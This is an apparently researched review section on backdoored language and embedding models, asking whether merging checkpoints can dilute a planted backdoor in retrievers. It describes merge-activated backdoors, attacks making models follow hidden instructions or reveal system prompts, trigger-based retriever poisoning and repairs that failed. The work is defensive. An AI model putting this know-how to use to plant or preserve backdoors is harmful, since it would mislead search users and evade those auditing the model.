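The 2026 tests on language models are less complete, and their results are mixed. The merge-activated backdoor in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* failed in merges of six models, but the attacker had not tuned it to work when the backdoored model made up such a small share of the merge. According to the paper, further tuning might help the attack in large merges, so this result doesn't show that merging six models is safe.

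*RogueMerge* (2026) tested defences against malicious models that developers merge into language models. Besides backdoors, its attacks include making a model follow instructions hidden in its input or reveal its system prompt, the developer's private instructions. Norm clipping, which limits the size of each task vector, left those two attacks largely unaffected, probably because they don't depend on large changes to the weights. For the other attacks, the paper calls the trade-off prohibitive. Fine-tuning the suspect model on clean instructions before the merge gave only limited protection.

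Finding the malicious parent by its weights did not work either. *RogueMerge* grouped task vectors into malicious and benign ones and used the silhouette score to measure how well the groups separated. The score is 1 for clearly separate groups and about 0 for overlapping ones, and here it was 0.02. An owner therefore can't expect such a comparison to show which model to leave out of the merge.

### A free defence or a new way in?

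Arora and colleagues presented merging as a free defence, while Zhang, Chi and colleagues presented it as a new opportunity for attackers. Their results are compatible because the two groups assumed different attackers and different alternatives to merging.

In the first reading, the attacker either planted a backdoor without expecting a merge or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. The owner already has the suspect model and would otherwise use it alone, where the attack success rate would be near 100%. In the second, the attacker plans for the merge and can study the base model, which is available to everyone who fine-tunes it. The developer wants to combine several skills and could have done so without the malicious model, in which case the success rate for an ordinary trigger would be near zero.

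BadMerging's 27% on CIFAR-100 is therefore a large improvement for an owner who would otherwise have deployed the suspect model, but a serious breach for a developer whose other nine models were clean. Merging can also make previously safer tasks more vulnerable. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a clean model for reading house numbers had an ASR of 36.2%, which rose to 73.1% after plain averaging with five other models, two of which had backdoors.

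A third possibility is that merging itself creates the backdoor, which makes the choice of baseline irrelevant. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models that look harmless individually can produce a merged model with a working backdoor.

Someone holding a suspect checkpoint usually can't tell which of these attackers made it. Accidental poisoning through a public data set fits the first type, since nobody involved had a reason to prepare for a merge. A stranger's checkpoint with unusually good benchmark results is harder to classify, because BadMerging's attacker would also use good results to get a model into a merge.

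## How are embedding models merged in practice?

Labs that build embedding models often merge several checkpoints before release, to improve quality rather than security. These checkpoints usually come from the lab's own training runs. Repairing a suspect download would normally mean merging checkpoints from third parties, and there is much less evidence that anyone does this with embedding models.

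### What the laboratories merge

NVIDIA has published one of the more detailed recipes. Moreira, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron ColEmbed V2*, describe three models that search document pages as images. These models don't reduce a page to a single vector. They keep one vector for each small piece of the query and the page, find the best match on the page for each query vector, and add up the results:

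score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Each released model is a weighted average of several parent models, eight for the 3-billion-parameter model and four each for the 4- and 8-billion models. The parents differ in their training data and in the random seed that determines which examples a run draws. Merging improved accuracy over the best single parent by 0.8% for the 3-billion model, 1.0% for the 4-billion model and 1.5% for the 8-billion model. Moreira and colleagues suggest that the gain may grow with model size, but three models are weak evidence, and the smallest also had a different base model and twice as many parents.

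Training one 8-billion-parameter parent model takes 3 hours and 40 minutes on eight GPUs, so training all four takes about 15 hours. A laboratory can therefore easily train its own sibling models and has little reason to look for them elsewhere.

*EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google built a small text embedding model by averaging the weights from several fine-tuning runs. Each run used a different mixture of the training tasks. An automated search chose the mixtures, starting from one that had worked before and ten random ones. On the multilingual part of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which averages scores from retrieval, classification and other tasks, three models each trained on a single mixture scored 60.4, 60.4 and 60.1. The merged model scored 61.2 and matched or beat all three on every type of task.

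*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler recipe than its predecessor's. The team averaged the last checkpoint of one fine-tuning run with a much earlier one from the same run. They found that this reduced the damage on tasks where the model had overfitted and further improved performance on some other tasks.

Google also makes its larger models by averaging checkpoints. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini Embedding*, tried averaging checkpoints from the same run and from different runs, with various weightings. They chose the final set partly by varying the data and partly by hand. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, describe much the same process for a model that also handles images, audio and video.

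*Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, used spherical interpolation (SLERP) instead of a plain mean to merge checkpoints saved during fine-tuning. The smallest model scored 64.33 on the multilingual benchmark, against 62.56 for a version without merging. The gain was 2.5 points in English and only 0.5 for code. The unmerged version was trained on data resampled to balance the tasks, so this comparison doesn't show how much the merged model improved on the best checkpoint that went into it.

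| Model | Merging rule | Parents | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron ColEmbed V2, 3B | Weighted average | 8 | Training data and seed |
| Nemotron ColEmbed V2, 4B and 8B | Weighted average | 4 each | Training data and seed |
| EmbeddingGemma | Plain average | 3 in the published comparison | Mixture of training tasks |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | Plain average | 2 | Stage of a single run |
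| Gemini Embedding | Average | Several | Data, with some selection by hand |
| Qwen3-Embedding | SLERP | Several | Stage of fine-tuning |

Moreira and colleagues also list NVIDIA's text model Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B among the merged models. Developers also merge rerankers, which read a query together with each candidate document and reorder the results of a first search. *Querit-Reranker* (2026) merges its developers' own checkpoints from different data mixtures and training runs.

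### How much of each parent SLERP keeps

Dilution depends on each parent's share of the merge, and with SLERP that share is less obvious than with a mean. For two sets of weights at an angle Ω, the rule is

slerp(θₐ, θ_b; t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θₐ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ_b

At t = ½, both SLERP coefficients equal 1 / (2 cos(Ω/2)). The full weights of sibling models are normally nearly parallel, which makes both coefficients almost exactly one half, so SLERP and plain averaging give nearly the same model.

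Some developers apply SLERP to the task vectors instead, and the angle between these is much larger. With a cosine similarity of 0.55, about what Pawlak and colleagues measured between sibling image models, each coefficient is 0.57. If the task vectors are at right angles, each is 0.71. A backdoor in only one parent would keep 57% or 71% of its strength in these cases, instead of 50%. Anyone using a SLERP recipe as a repair should therefore check which vectors it interpolates.

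SLERP merges two models at a time, so merging more takes several steps. *Querit-Reranker* sets the coefficient for each new checkpoint to its own weight divided by the total weight so far, including its own. With three equal checkpoints, the second enters at ½ and the third at ⅓, which leaves each with about a third of the merge. Using ½ at every step would give the last checkpoint half the merge and the first two a quarter each. If a suspect checkpoint came last, merging more checkpoints before it would not dilute it.

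### Why merging improves embedding models

Researchers disagree about why merging helps. Li, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Improving General Text Embedding Model*, blamed conflict between tasks during joint training. They trained BERT models on retrieval and on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, both separately and together. The jointly trained Chinese model did worse than the separately trained ones on 13 of 16 tests, and the English one on 12 of 25. Joint training also skewed the weights towards the larger data set.

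To fix this, they trained the specialist models separately and then merged them. They set the merging weights and the overall length of the merged task vector with a short optimisation on 32,000 examples. The average score rose from 60.1 to 60.5 in English and from 51.2 to 52.9 in Chinese.

They then did the same with the 330 training tasks of Instructor, an existing embedding model. They sorted the tasks into three clusters, fine-tuned one model on each and merged the three. The average score over 56 tests rose from 61.6 to 62.3. Retrieval improved by 3.4 points, while classification fell by 1.3. The special optimisation contributed little here, since TIES reached 62.2 without it.

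This work inspired the merging in Qwen3-Embedding, and four of its six authors also worked on that model, so the two results are not independent.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings*, found little conflict between training sets for merging to repair. They took equal-sized samples from 31 training sets and trained one model on each pair. Only about 2% of the pairs had a higher loss when trained jointly than when trained separately. When they retrained the three worst pairs on the full data, the joint models did better than the separate ones on nearly every type of task.

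Merging specialists also scored lower than joint training overall. With a 4-billion-parameter base model, joint training scored 69.1 on the English benchmark, a merge of one specialist per task scored 65.7, and a merge of one model per data set scored 47.1. But the merge of task specialists was better at retrieval, scoring 57.2 against 55.0 for joint training, which agrees with the Instructor result. This is probably because the merge weighted each specialist in proportion to its training data. With equal weights, the retrieval score dropped to 46.7.

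Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore merge generalists. They draw random samples from the whole training collection, train a model on each sample and merge the results, a method adapted from bagging, which combines the predictions of models trained on different samples. These are the scores with samples of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the data:

| Base model and benchmark | Joint training | Merge of five |
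|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English tasks | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| 0.6B, code retrieval | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| 4B, English tasks | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| 4B, code retrieval | 65.2 | 66.7 |

The gain is largest on code, which was absent from the training data in this test. But the five samples add up to three times the original data, so the merge takes three times as much training. A version that needs no extra training splits the original data into two halves. It still improved the smaller model on both benchmarks. The larger model improved on code but fell slightly on English tasks, to 68.9.

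### Merging other people's checkpoints

The laboratories' reports on embedding models all describe a developer combining its own runs, so they don't support the common claim that users routinely merge checkpoints from public hubs. MergeKit, an open-source library, makes such merges easy and offers most of the rules discussed here, but its availability doesn't show how many people use it on retrievers. A proper test would be to count the embedding models on a hub that declare parents from other teams and measure how often people download them.

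The closest published case is a research experiment in *Effect of Model Merging in Domain-Specific Ad-hoc Retrieval* (Sasaki, Ohshima and colleagues, 2025). The researchers merged the public retriever e5-mistral-7b-instruct with models that other teams had trained further on medical or Japanese text. All the models descend from the language model Mistral-7B, but only e5-mistral could retrieve documents before merging. According to the paper, people had until then used merging mainly for models that generate text or images.

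They divided the network's 32 layers into a lower and an upper half and gave the retriever a separate weight in each. They tried 23 combinations on up to 1,000 queries with known answers. The measure was nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results:

| Test collection | Retriever alone | Merged | Retriever's weight, lower / upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
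| NFCorpus (medical) | 39.0 | 40.6 | 0.75 / 1.00 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 77.3 | 77.6 | 0.75 / 1.00 |
| MIRACL (Japanese) | 75.5 | 77.9 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| JQaRA (Japanese) | 60.8 | 63.9 | 0.50 / 1.00 |

All the gains except the one on SciFact were statistically significant. With only 50 queries for tuning, merging beat LoRA fine-tuning by more than four points on three of the collections. LoRA did far better than merging on SciFact with the full set of queries, scoring 85.8.

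Merging checkpoints trained by different people can produce a better retriever, but the merge weights that gave the best retrieval would make a poor repair. On three of the four collections, they left the upper half of the original retriever unchanged. The merged models also kept its word vectors, so a backdoor stored in the vector of a rare trigger word would not be diluted.

Merging two retrievers from different teams can make their final layers cancel out, a problem that classifiers with fixed labels don't have. Reversing every vector a model produces doesn't change any cosine similarity, so the rankings stay the same. EmbeddingGemma and Gemini Embedding add a randomly initialized final layer. If two teams added such a layer to the same base model and ended up with weights W and −W, their models would rank documents identically, but the average of the two layers would be zero and the merged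 model would produce no usable vectors. Exact cancellation is very unlikely, but a partial mismatch could still spoil retrieval. A laboratory can avoid the problem by partly training the new layer before branching its runs.

Two checkpoints can also differ in how they turn a text into a vector. Qwen3-Embedding reads the text from left to right and uses the vector at the last position. The Google models use the whole text to compute the vector at each position, then average these vectors. A merged model can follow only one of these conventions, so two checkpoints may not merge well even if they share a base model and have matching layer sizes.

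### How independent are the parents?

Parents from one laboratory usually share much of their training data. In the bagging recipe, a given training example appears in three of the five samples on average. If 1% of the collection is poisoned, about 1% of each random sample will be poisoned too, even if the samples have no examples in common, so every parent can learn the same backdoor.

Changing the mixture of tasks, as Google did for EmbeddingGemma, separates the parents only if some mixtures leave the poisoned data set out or use very little of it. The parents of EmbeddingGemma 2 are closer still. Their average is

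½(θ_early + θ_final) = θ_early + ½(θ_final − θ_early)

so it halves only what the model learned between the two checkpoints. A backdoor that was complete by the earlier one stays at full strength.

Different teams' training data also overlaps. Three teams (Li, Nie and colleagues; Zhang, Zhang and colleagues; and the Qwen3-Embedding team) all used four large sets of questions with matching passages, MS MARCO, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and DuReader, and data on whether one sentence implies another. Choosing siblings from three organisations would not protect an owner against poison in any of these datasets.

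Embedding models can also be related through a teacher. The first EmbeddingGemma learned partly by imitating the vectors of Gemini Embedding, and EmbeddingGemma 2 imitated those of Gemini Embedding 2. Both teachers are merged models. A student could learn a teacher's response to a trigger without inheriting any of its weights, if the trigger appeared in the texts used for imitation.

A released merge also counts as one parent, however many models went into it, because it is a single set of weights. The 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model was merged from four models, but averaging it with one sibling gives a merge with two parents, not five.

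### What a hub page reveals about ancestry

A model's page on a hub such as Hugging Face can name its base model, its training data and, for a merge, the models that were merged. The uploader supplies this information, and the hub doesn't retrain the model to check it. The page can be incomplete even if the uploader is honest. For example, the technical report on Qwen3-Embedding ends its list of fine-tuning sets with "etc.", and the uploader of a small fine-tune may not know what the base model was trained on.

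If two checkpoints have almost the same task vector, one is probably a copy or a close descendant of the other. Li, Nie and colleagues found that the length of a task vector grew in proportion to the amount of data, so it gives a rough idea of how much training a model has had. Neither measurement identifies the data, so two checkpoints can look unrelated and still have learned from the same poisoned collection.

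## Does the repair work for embedding models and retrievers?

A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no test of merging as a backdoor repair on a text embedding model or a retriever, although one may have appeared elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other repairs on backdoored retrievers and from the merges of CLIP image encoders. Based on this evidence, merging could plausibly work when the attacker's document is unrelated to the query, but this is much less certain when the document is on the query's subject.

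### Repairs that failed on a backdoored retriever

Xu and colleagues planted backdoors in two open text retrievers, E5 and Contriever, and connected each to a search agent, a language model that writes its own queries, reads the top three passages and decides whether to search again. One backdoor made the retriever return the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral whenever the user's question contained the word "author". On 1,000 questions from each of the test sets HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the article reached the top three in every search round for at least 99.8% of triggered questions. The original retrievers never returned it for the same questions without the trigger.

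Another backdoor had no particular target. It moved irrelevant passages up the search rankings and useful ones down. When the trigger was present, the F1 score of the agent's answers, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points. A third backdoor kept the agent searching and, at its strongest setting, lengthened the average search by 78% to 88%.

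Xu and colleagues then tried three repairs on E5, none of which involved weight averaging or any other kind of merging. They fine-tuned the retriever on 27,500 clean pairs of queries and passages for up to 30 epochs. They also set the smallest 30% of its weights to zero before the same fine-tuning. In the third repair, overwriting, the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and trains it away again, in the hope that the unknown one will go with it. The table gives F1 scores for questions without and with the attacker's trigger:

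| Repair | HotpotQA, clean / triggered | TriviaQA, clean / triggered |
|---|---|---|
| None (backdoor without a target) | 54.0 / 25.6 | 72.4 / 46.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.5 / 25.5 | 70.6 / 47.5 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 54.2 / 25.5 | 71.7 / 47.6 |
| None (Pavia Cathedral backdoor) | 57.0 / 28.1 | 71.2 / 48.7 |
| Overwriting with many target documents | 53.6 / 27.5 | 70.6 / 47.7 |
| Overwriting with one target document | 56.0 / 26.0 | 71.0 / 48.0 |

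For each repair, Xu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best triggered score, so these are the most favourable results. Even so, triggered questions scored 23 to 30 points below clean ones. When overwriting used one target document, the defender's own backdoor at first worked on every pair in a training sample but later worked on none, while the attacker's backdoor remained. The method came from image classification, and Xu and colleagues leave adapting it effectively to retrieval for later work.

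These failures are weak evidence about whether merging works. Clean fine-tuning also failed on the backdoored text classifiers in the *Fine-mixing* experiments, but it worked much better once the base model's weights were mixed in. Training on clean queries does little to change weights that matter only when the trigger is present. Averaging with the base model shrinks the backdoor's changes to those weights, even without a query that activates the backdoor.

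In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues applied a short version of the overwriting treatment to the Pavia Cathedral backdoor, plus a step meant to hide the backdoor from detectors. Triggered F1 on HotpotQA rose from 26.3 to 36.4, but the article still reached the top three for 98.8% of triggered questions. An agent can ignore an irrelevant passage, find the evidence in a later round or answer from memory. Better answers therefore don't prove that the retriever has recovered, and a test of merging has to measure the ranking directly.

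Fine-tuning did no better against an attack that edits the weights directly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, altered two open embedding models to return false passages for 100 chosen questions per data set. The question itself is the trigger, so no trigger word is needed. Each question had five false passages. With Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on the MS MARCO data set, the average number of these in the top five results rose from 1.87 to 4.84. Further fine-tuning on harmless pairs lowered it only to 4.29, which left 81.5% of the increase. On the two other data sets, 85.7% and 94.3% of the increase remained.

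The unaltered retriever's figure of 1.87 is the floor for any repair here, because the false passages were on topic and often ranked highly even with that retriever. On HotpotQA the floor was 4.72 out of five, so a perfect repair would hardly have changed the results, but it would have helped a good deal on MS MARCO. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model gave the false answer to 78% of questions with the altered retriever, 29% with the unaltered one, and 5% when the collection contained no false passages.

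The edit changed only 1.6% of the model's parameters, all of them in later layers. Plain averaging would dilute it like any other change. But the merges of e5-mistral that gave the best retrieval mostly left the later half of the network unchanged, and such a merge would keep the edit at full strength.

### A backdoor set off by grammatical mistakes

Long and colleagues attacked DPR, a retriever with one encoder for queries and another for passages. In a fifth of the training pairs, both the question and its matching passage contained grammatical mistakes, and the model learned to match ungrammatical texts with one another. The researchers also put mistakes into 10,000 of the 21 million passages in the collection, or 0.048%. The attack succeeded on a query if at least one of these passages reached the top k. The attack success rate (ASR) for ungrammatical queries, in per cent, was:

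| Questions | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 25 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 18.9 | 26.1 | 36.6 | 46.0 |
| WebQuestions | 12.5 | 17.7 | 26.7 | 35.3 |
| CuratedTREC | 8.8 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 31.1 |
| TriviaQA | 41.9 | 54.0 | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| SQuAD | 52.2 | 60.9 | 68.8 | 74.0 |

For queries without mistakes, the ASR was at most 1.5% in the top five and 6.1% in the top 50.

A search can return both the right passage and the attacker's, so Long and colleagues measured retrieval accuracy, which requires the right passage to be in the top k results, and safe retrieval accuracy, which also requires that none of the attacker's passages be there. For ungrammatical SQuAD questions with k = 50, retrieval accuracy was 49.1% and safe retrieval accuracy was 14.8%. A merge could therefore restore the right passage to the results without removing the attacker's, and it would look like a repair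 if judged by retrieval accuracy alone.

The clean-model rate also depends on the cutoff. When Long and colleagues ran ungrammatical queries through a clean version of Contriever, the attacker's passages reached the top five for 1.6% of queries and the top 25 for 8.9%. For the backdoored version, the rates were 8.9% and 35.5%. An ASR of 8.9% therefore matches the backdoored model at the top-five cutoff but the clean model at the top-25 cutoff. For DPR, they report the clean model's rate only for queries without mistakes, so the DPR figures lack a clean baseline for ungrammatical queries.

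None of the defences tested changed the weights. Filtering out passages that a language model found improbable didn't work, because passages with a few mistakes look much like the rest of Wikipedia. Filtering by the length of the embedding failed for the same reason. Asking ChatGPT to rephrase each query worked, since it corrected the mistakes. In a test on a smaller collection, the ASR in the top 50 fell from 15.3% to 1.3%, about the rate for queries that never had mistakes. But rephrasing can change what a query means, and it helps only if it removes the trigger.

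### How far the CLIP merges apply

Pawlak and colleagues found that averaging ten CLIP image encoders for the same task almost erased an ordinary backdoor. The result is relevant to retrievers because CLIP, like most of them, was trained contrastively and compares vectors by cosine similarity. Its classifier is in effect a search system that takes the picture as the query and returns the closest class description. The experiment therefore shows that averaging can undo a trigger's effect on an embedding as well as on a classification layer.

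The tiny search system is easy to repair, though. It had 100 class descriptions, compared with millions of documents in a real collection. Pawlak and colleagues fine-tuned only the image encoder, so the class descriptions had the same vectors before and after the merge. Fine-tuning had also taught every image encoder to place a picture near its correct description, so on every input the correct description competed strongly with the attacker's class. A search engine query may have no such competitor, because the collection may contain no good answer.

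The ASR is also stricter for the attacker because it counts only first place. If the target class came second on every triggered picture, the ASR would be zero, but a search system that returns ten documents would show an attacker's document ranked second every time. The near-zero ASRs after the CLIP merges don't measure how far the target class fell in the ranking.

Some of the attacks that survived the CLIP merges exploited a weakness in the base model, and retrievers have such weaknesses too. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tests documents that an attacker has optimised to rank highly in an unmodified retriever. It adds 10 or 50 of them to collections of millions and counts an attack as successful if at least one reaches the top 20. These documents don't rely on a backdoor in the weights, so merging has nothing to dilute, and other models built from the same base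 may well share the weakness.

### From one label to a ranked list

A repaired classifier has to put one label, the correct one, ahead of the attacker's. A retriever has no correct label to return to. Write d* for the attacker's document and s_k for the score of the honest document in kth place. The attack succeeds when

s(q, d*) − s_k(q) > 0

The attacker's document stays out of the top ten only if it scores below the tenth-highest-scoring legitimate document. The same merged model can therefore be safe in one system and unsafe in another that shows more results. Xu and colleagues point out that raising every document's score by the same amount has no effect, because the order stays the same.

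Published success rates for retrievers are hard to compare because each group measures success differently. Long and colleagues count a query as a success if any one of 10,000 passages reaches the top k. Xu and colleagues record whether a single document appears in the top three in any round of searching or in all rounds. Liu and colleagues report how many of five false passages reach the top five. A merge could therefore appear to work under one of these measures but not another.

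Merging also invalidates the index, because a query vector and a document vector are comparable only if the same model, or a matching pair of encoders, produced them. An owner who merges the retriever but keeps the old index would compare queries from the merged model with documents encoded by the suspect model, which could harm ordinary retrieval and preserve part of the backdoor. Xu and colleagues re-encoded the whole collection for every repaired checkpoint they tested. A retriever like DPR also has two encoders, and the owner would have to average each with its counterparts in the other models.

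Some methods from the classifier experiments have no direct equivalent for embedding models. Module switching needs an artificial input for each class to choose between its two candidate models. An embedding model has no classes, and treating every document as a class would require millions of artificial inputs. Xu and colleagues adapted a similar backdoor detection method to search for an artificial prefix that moves the query's vector as far as possible. Their version needs a clean reference retriever for comparison, which the suspect model's owner may not have. Plain averaging is the easiest of these methods to transfer because it needs neither classes nor a reference model.

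### How many siblings would a search engine need?

An invented example shows how much depends on the document and the cutoff. Suppose the attacker's document is on the query's subject and scores 0.60 without the trigger and 0.95 with it. Hold the honest documents' scores fixed, and let tenth place require 0.70. If averaging n models, one of them backdoored, divides the trigger's effect by n, the document scores

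0.60 + 0.35/n

An off-topic document, such as an advertisement, might score only 0.20 without the trigger. The trigger must add 0.75 to bring the score to 0.95, so after averaging the document scores 0.20 + 0.75/n.

| Models averaged | On-topic document's score | In the top ten if tenth place needs 0.70? | If it needs 0.65? | Off-topic document's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
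| 2 | 0.78 | Yes | Yes | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.72 | Yes | Yes | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.69 | No | Yes | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.66 | No | Yes | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.64 | No | No | 0.29 |

The off-topic document drops out as soon as the suspect has one sibling. The on-topic document stays in with three models and drops out with four. If tenth place needs only 0.65, perhaps because few honest documents cover the subject, removing it takes eight models. In general, n has to exceed the trigger's boost divided by the distance between the cutoff and the document's ordinary score:

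n > boost / (s_k − ordinary score)

Returning more results lowers the cutoff, which raises n. If the system returned 50 documents and the cutoff for fiftieth place were 0.61, the repair would take 36 models. Once the cutoff falls below 0.60, no number of models is enough, because the document would be in the results even without a backdoor.

Queries also differ in their distance to the cutoff. If that distance has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the ASR for on-topic documents would be 93% with two models, 63% with three, 40% with four and 13% with eight, against 2% for a clean model. The ASR falls more slowly here than in the earlier classifier example, where the clean evidence varied less relative to its mean. With such a spread, each added model would lower the ASR gradually, without the sudden drop that some classifiers showed.

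The same arithmetic applies when parents share a backdoor. If j of the n parents have it, the on-topic document scores 0.60 + 0.35j/n, which is above 0.70 when more than 29% of the parents are backdoored. For the off-topic document, the threshold is 67%. With the lower cutoff of 0.65, the on-topic threshold falls to 14%, so one backdoored parent among seven would put the document's score at about the cutoff.

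In practice, merging would also change the scores of honest documents. It often improves ordinary retrieval, which may push relevant documents up and make the top ten harder for a malicious document to enter. A poorly matched merge could lower retrieval quality and make the top ten easier to enter, which would weaken the repair as well as the search engine.

### Reasons to expect success

The dilution argument is about weights, so it applies whether the network outputs a label, a sentence or a vector. Arora and colleagues and *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* reported that averaging also weakened backdoors in models that write text, so the effect isn't limited to classifiers. A good repair must also preserve retrieval quality, and the laboratories' own merges show that averaging well-matched embedding models does this.

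Some retrieval backdoors should even be easier to dilute than a classifier's, because they change both sides of the comparison. Suppose the trigger adds δ to the query's vector q, and the backdoor also adds ε to the vector d of the attacker's document. If averaging divides both by n, the inner product becomes

(q + δ/n) · (d + ε/n) = q·d + (δ·d + q·ε)/n + δ·ε/n²

The last term falls as 1/n². In the example, if the whole boost of 0.35 came from that term, averaging two models would reduce it to 0.0875, enough to drop the on-topic document out of the top ten, instead of the four models needed before. The attack by Long and colleagues plausibly has a large last term, since it matches mistakes in the query with mistakes in the passage. Averaging benefits less from this term when the trigger appears only in the query, although training may still have moved the target document's embedding. In the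 tests by Xu and colleagues, the Pavia Cathedral article turned up for 1.8% to 2.7% of questions without the trigger, whereas the original retriever had never returned it for such questions.

Off-topic documents also start far down the ranking, and experiments suggest that this makes them harder to promote. *DisarmRAG* (2025) trained a retriever to respond to a single trigger with both misleading passages about the query's subject and an unrelated instruction. The passages reached the top five every time, but the instruction never did. The instruction reached the top five for every query when training promoted it alone. The paper's explanation is that training strengthens an existing association more easily than it creates one between unrelated texts.

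### Reasons for doubt

An attacker who wants to spread false information will usually write about the subject of the query. Such a document starts close to the top-ten cutoff, so even a small remnant of the backdoor can push it past. Most owners will struggle to find the three or seven independent siblings used in the example, especially because teams train on many of the same public data sets.

Off-topic documents may also be harder to push out of the top results than the example suggests. *DisarmRAG* also tested a search engine that took 70% of each score from the backdoored retriever and 30% from BM25, a standard keyword method. The unrelated instruction still reached the top five for every query. Averaging with one sibling would dilute the backdoor more, to 50%, but the result shows that mild dilution isn't enough. The attack by Long and colleagues worked about as well with film reviews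 as with Wikipedia passages, with a top-25 ASR of 14.5% for reviews and 11.8% for passages.

Cosine similarity can hide how strong a backdoor is. It can't exceed 1, so a score of 0.95 looks close to the maximum, but the vector behind it can still have a great deal of strength in reserve. Suppose q and d both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.20, and the trigger adds A times d to the query's vector before the model rescales it to length 1. After averaging n models, the cosine is

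(0.20 + A/n) / √(1 + 0.40A/n + (A/n)²)

With A = 3, the suspect alone scores 0.96, about the same as before. But the score falls more slowly as models are added, to 0.87 with two models, 0.77 with three and just under 0.70 with four. Removing the off-topic document now takes four models instead of two. With A = 10, the suspect alone scores 0.995, only slightly higher, but removing the document takes 14 models. An owner can't use the suspect's scores to distinguish these cases, even if they know the trigger. It is unknown how often trained backdoors have this much hidden strength, and this is probably the greatest uncertainty in applying the classifier results to retrieval.

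Search agents are also harder to protect because they search repeatedly. In the system that Xu and colleagues tested, every query the agent sends includes the user's original question, so a trigger in the question is present in each round. If a merge cut the ASR to 20% per round and the rounds were independent, the attacker's document would still appear at least once in 49% of three-round searches. The figure would probably be lower in practice because the queries resemble one another, but it would still be above the single-search rate that most experiments report.

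On this evidence, averaging with three or more independent siblings will probably weaken a backdoor that promotes an off-topic document, as long as the trigger doesn't exploit the base model. For on-topic documents, the outcome depends on the size of the trigger's boost and the document's distance from the cutoff, and nobody has measured either in real retrievers.

### An experiment that would settle it

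Existing methods are enough to run the missing experiment. Researchers could start from one public base model and train eight clean retrievers and one with a backdoor, using different random seeds and, where possible, different data. They would then average the backdoored retriever with one, two, three, five and seven of the clean ones in separate merges.

They would repeat the merges with two other kinds of parent. In one set, each parent would have a backdoor with its own trigger and document. In the other, several parents would share a backdoor because they had trained separately on the same poisoned data. Four-parent merges with the shared backdoor in one, two, three or all four parents would cover both thresholds in the example, 29% for on-topic documents and 67% for off-topic ones. Adding merges of exact copies would show whether separate training makes a shared backdoor any easier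 to remove, which the classifier experiments also left open.

Each backdoor should come in two versions, one promoting an on-topic document and the other an off-topic document. A document can count as on-topic if a clean retriever ranks it between 20th and 100th for the test queries, and as off-topic if the retriever ranks it below 10,000th.

For every triggered query, the researchers should record the rank and score of the attacker's document and the scores of the 50 best honest documents. A single run would give the ASR at every cutoff from 1 to 50, including those that earlier studies used. The scores would also test the dilution account directly. If simple dilution holds, the score of the attacker's document should fall roughly in a straight line when plotted against 1/n. If the score stays high at first and then drops, the backdoor had hidden strength.

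Three comparisons would make the results interpretable:

- The same triggered queries, run through each clean sibling and through a merge of clean siblings only, give the clean-model rate at each cutoff.
- Ordinary queries show what the merge costs in retrieval quality. The usual measure, nDCG@10, should be compared with both the suspect's score and the best clean sibling's, since an owner who trusts that sibling could use it alone.
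- Each merge needs a freshly encoded index. Running some merges with the suspect's old index as well would show how much of the backdoor lies in the document vectors.

With 1,000 queries per condition, the margin of error is about three percentage points when the ASR is near 50%, and smaller near zero. Building the indexes would take most of the compute. Five merge sizes, three kinds of parent and three random seeds make 45 merges, and indexing 21 million passages for each would take almost a billion encodings. A collection of a few hundred thousand passages would need far less compute. It would also have fewer legitimate documents close to each query, which lowers the cutoff and makes the attacker's document harder to remove, so a repair that worked there would probably work on a larger collection too.

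A merge could reasonably be counted as successful if it brings the ASR to within three points of the clean model's rate, at the cutoff the search system uses, without lowering nDCG@10 below the suspect model's. If merges met that standard only for off-topic documents, owners could use them against advertising and spam but would need another defence against false information about the query's subject.

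## How should a suspect embedding checkpoint be merged and checked?

Without a published test on retrievers, an owner who wants to try merging has to assemble a procedure from results on classifiers, image encoders and other repairs. Some of its steps have much better support than others:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Find at least three siblings with the suspect's base model and tokenizer, from different trainers and different data | Merging experiments support the shared base; the need for separate data is an inference |
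| Compare task vectors to find copies and descendants | Inference |
| Average all the parents with equal weights | Tests on text classifiers and CLIP; inference for retrievers |
| Encode the whole collection again | Follows from how retrievers work |
| Measure retrieval on ordinary queries | Standard practice, but uninformative about the backdoor |
| Look for documents and query words with odd results | Inference from one study of backdoored retrievers |
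| Plant a harmless test backdoor in a private copy | Similar tests in other repairs, with a misleading result in one |

### Choosing the parents

The owner should get the base model from its original publisher and subtract its weights from the suspect's. If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of that base, the difference, or task vector, will normally be short compared with the base weights. A very long task vector suggests that the model's page names the wrong base.

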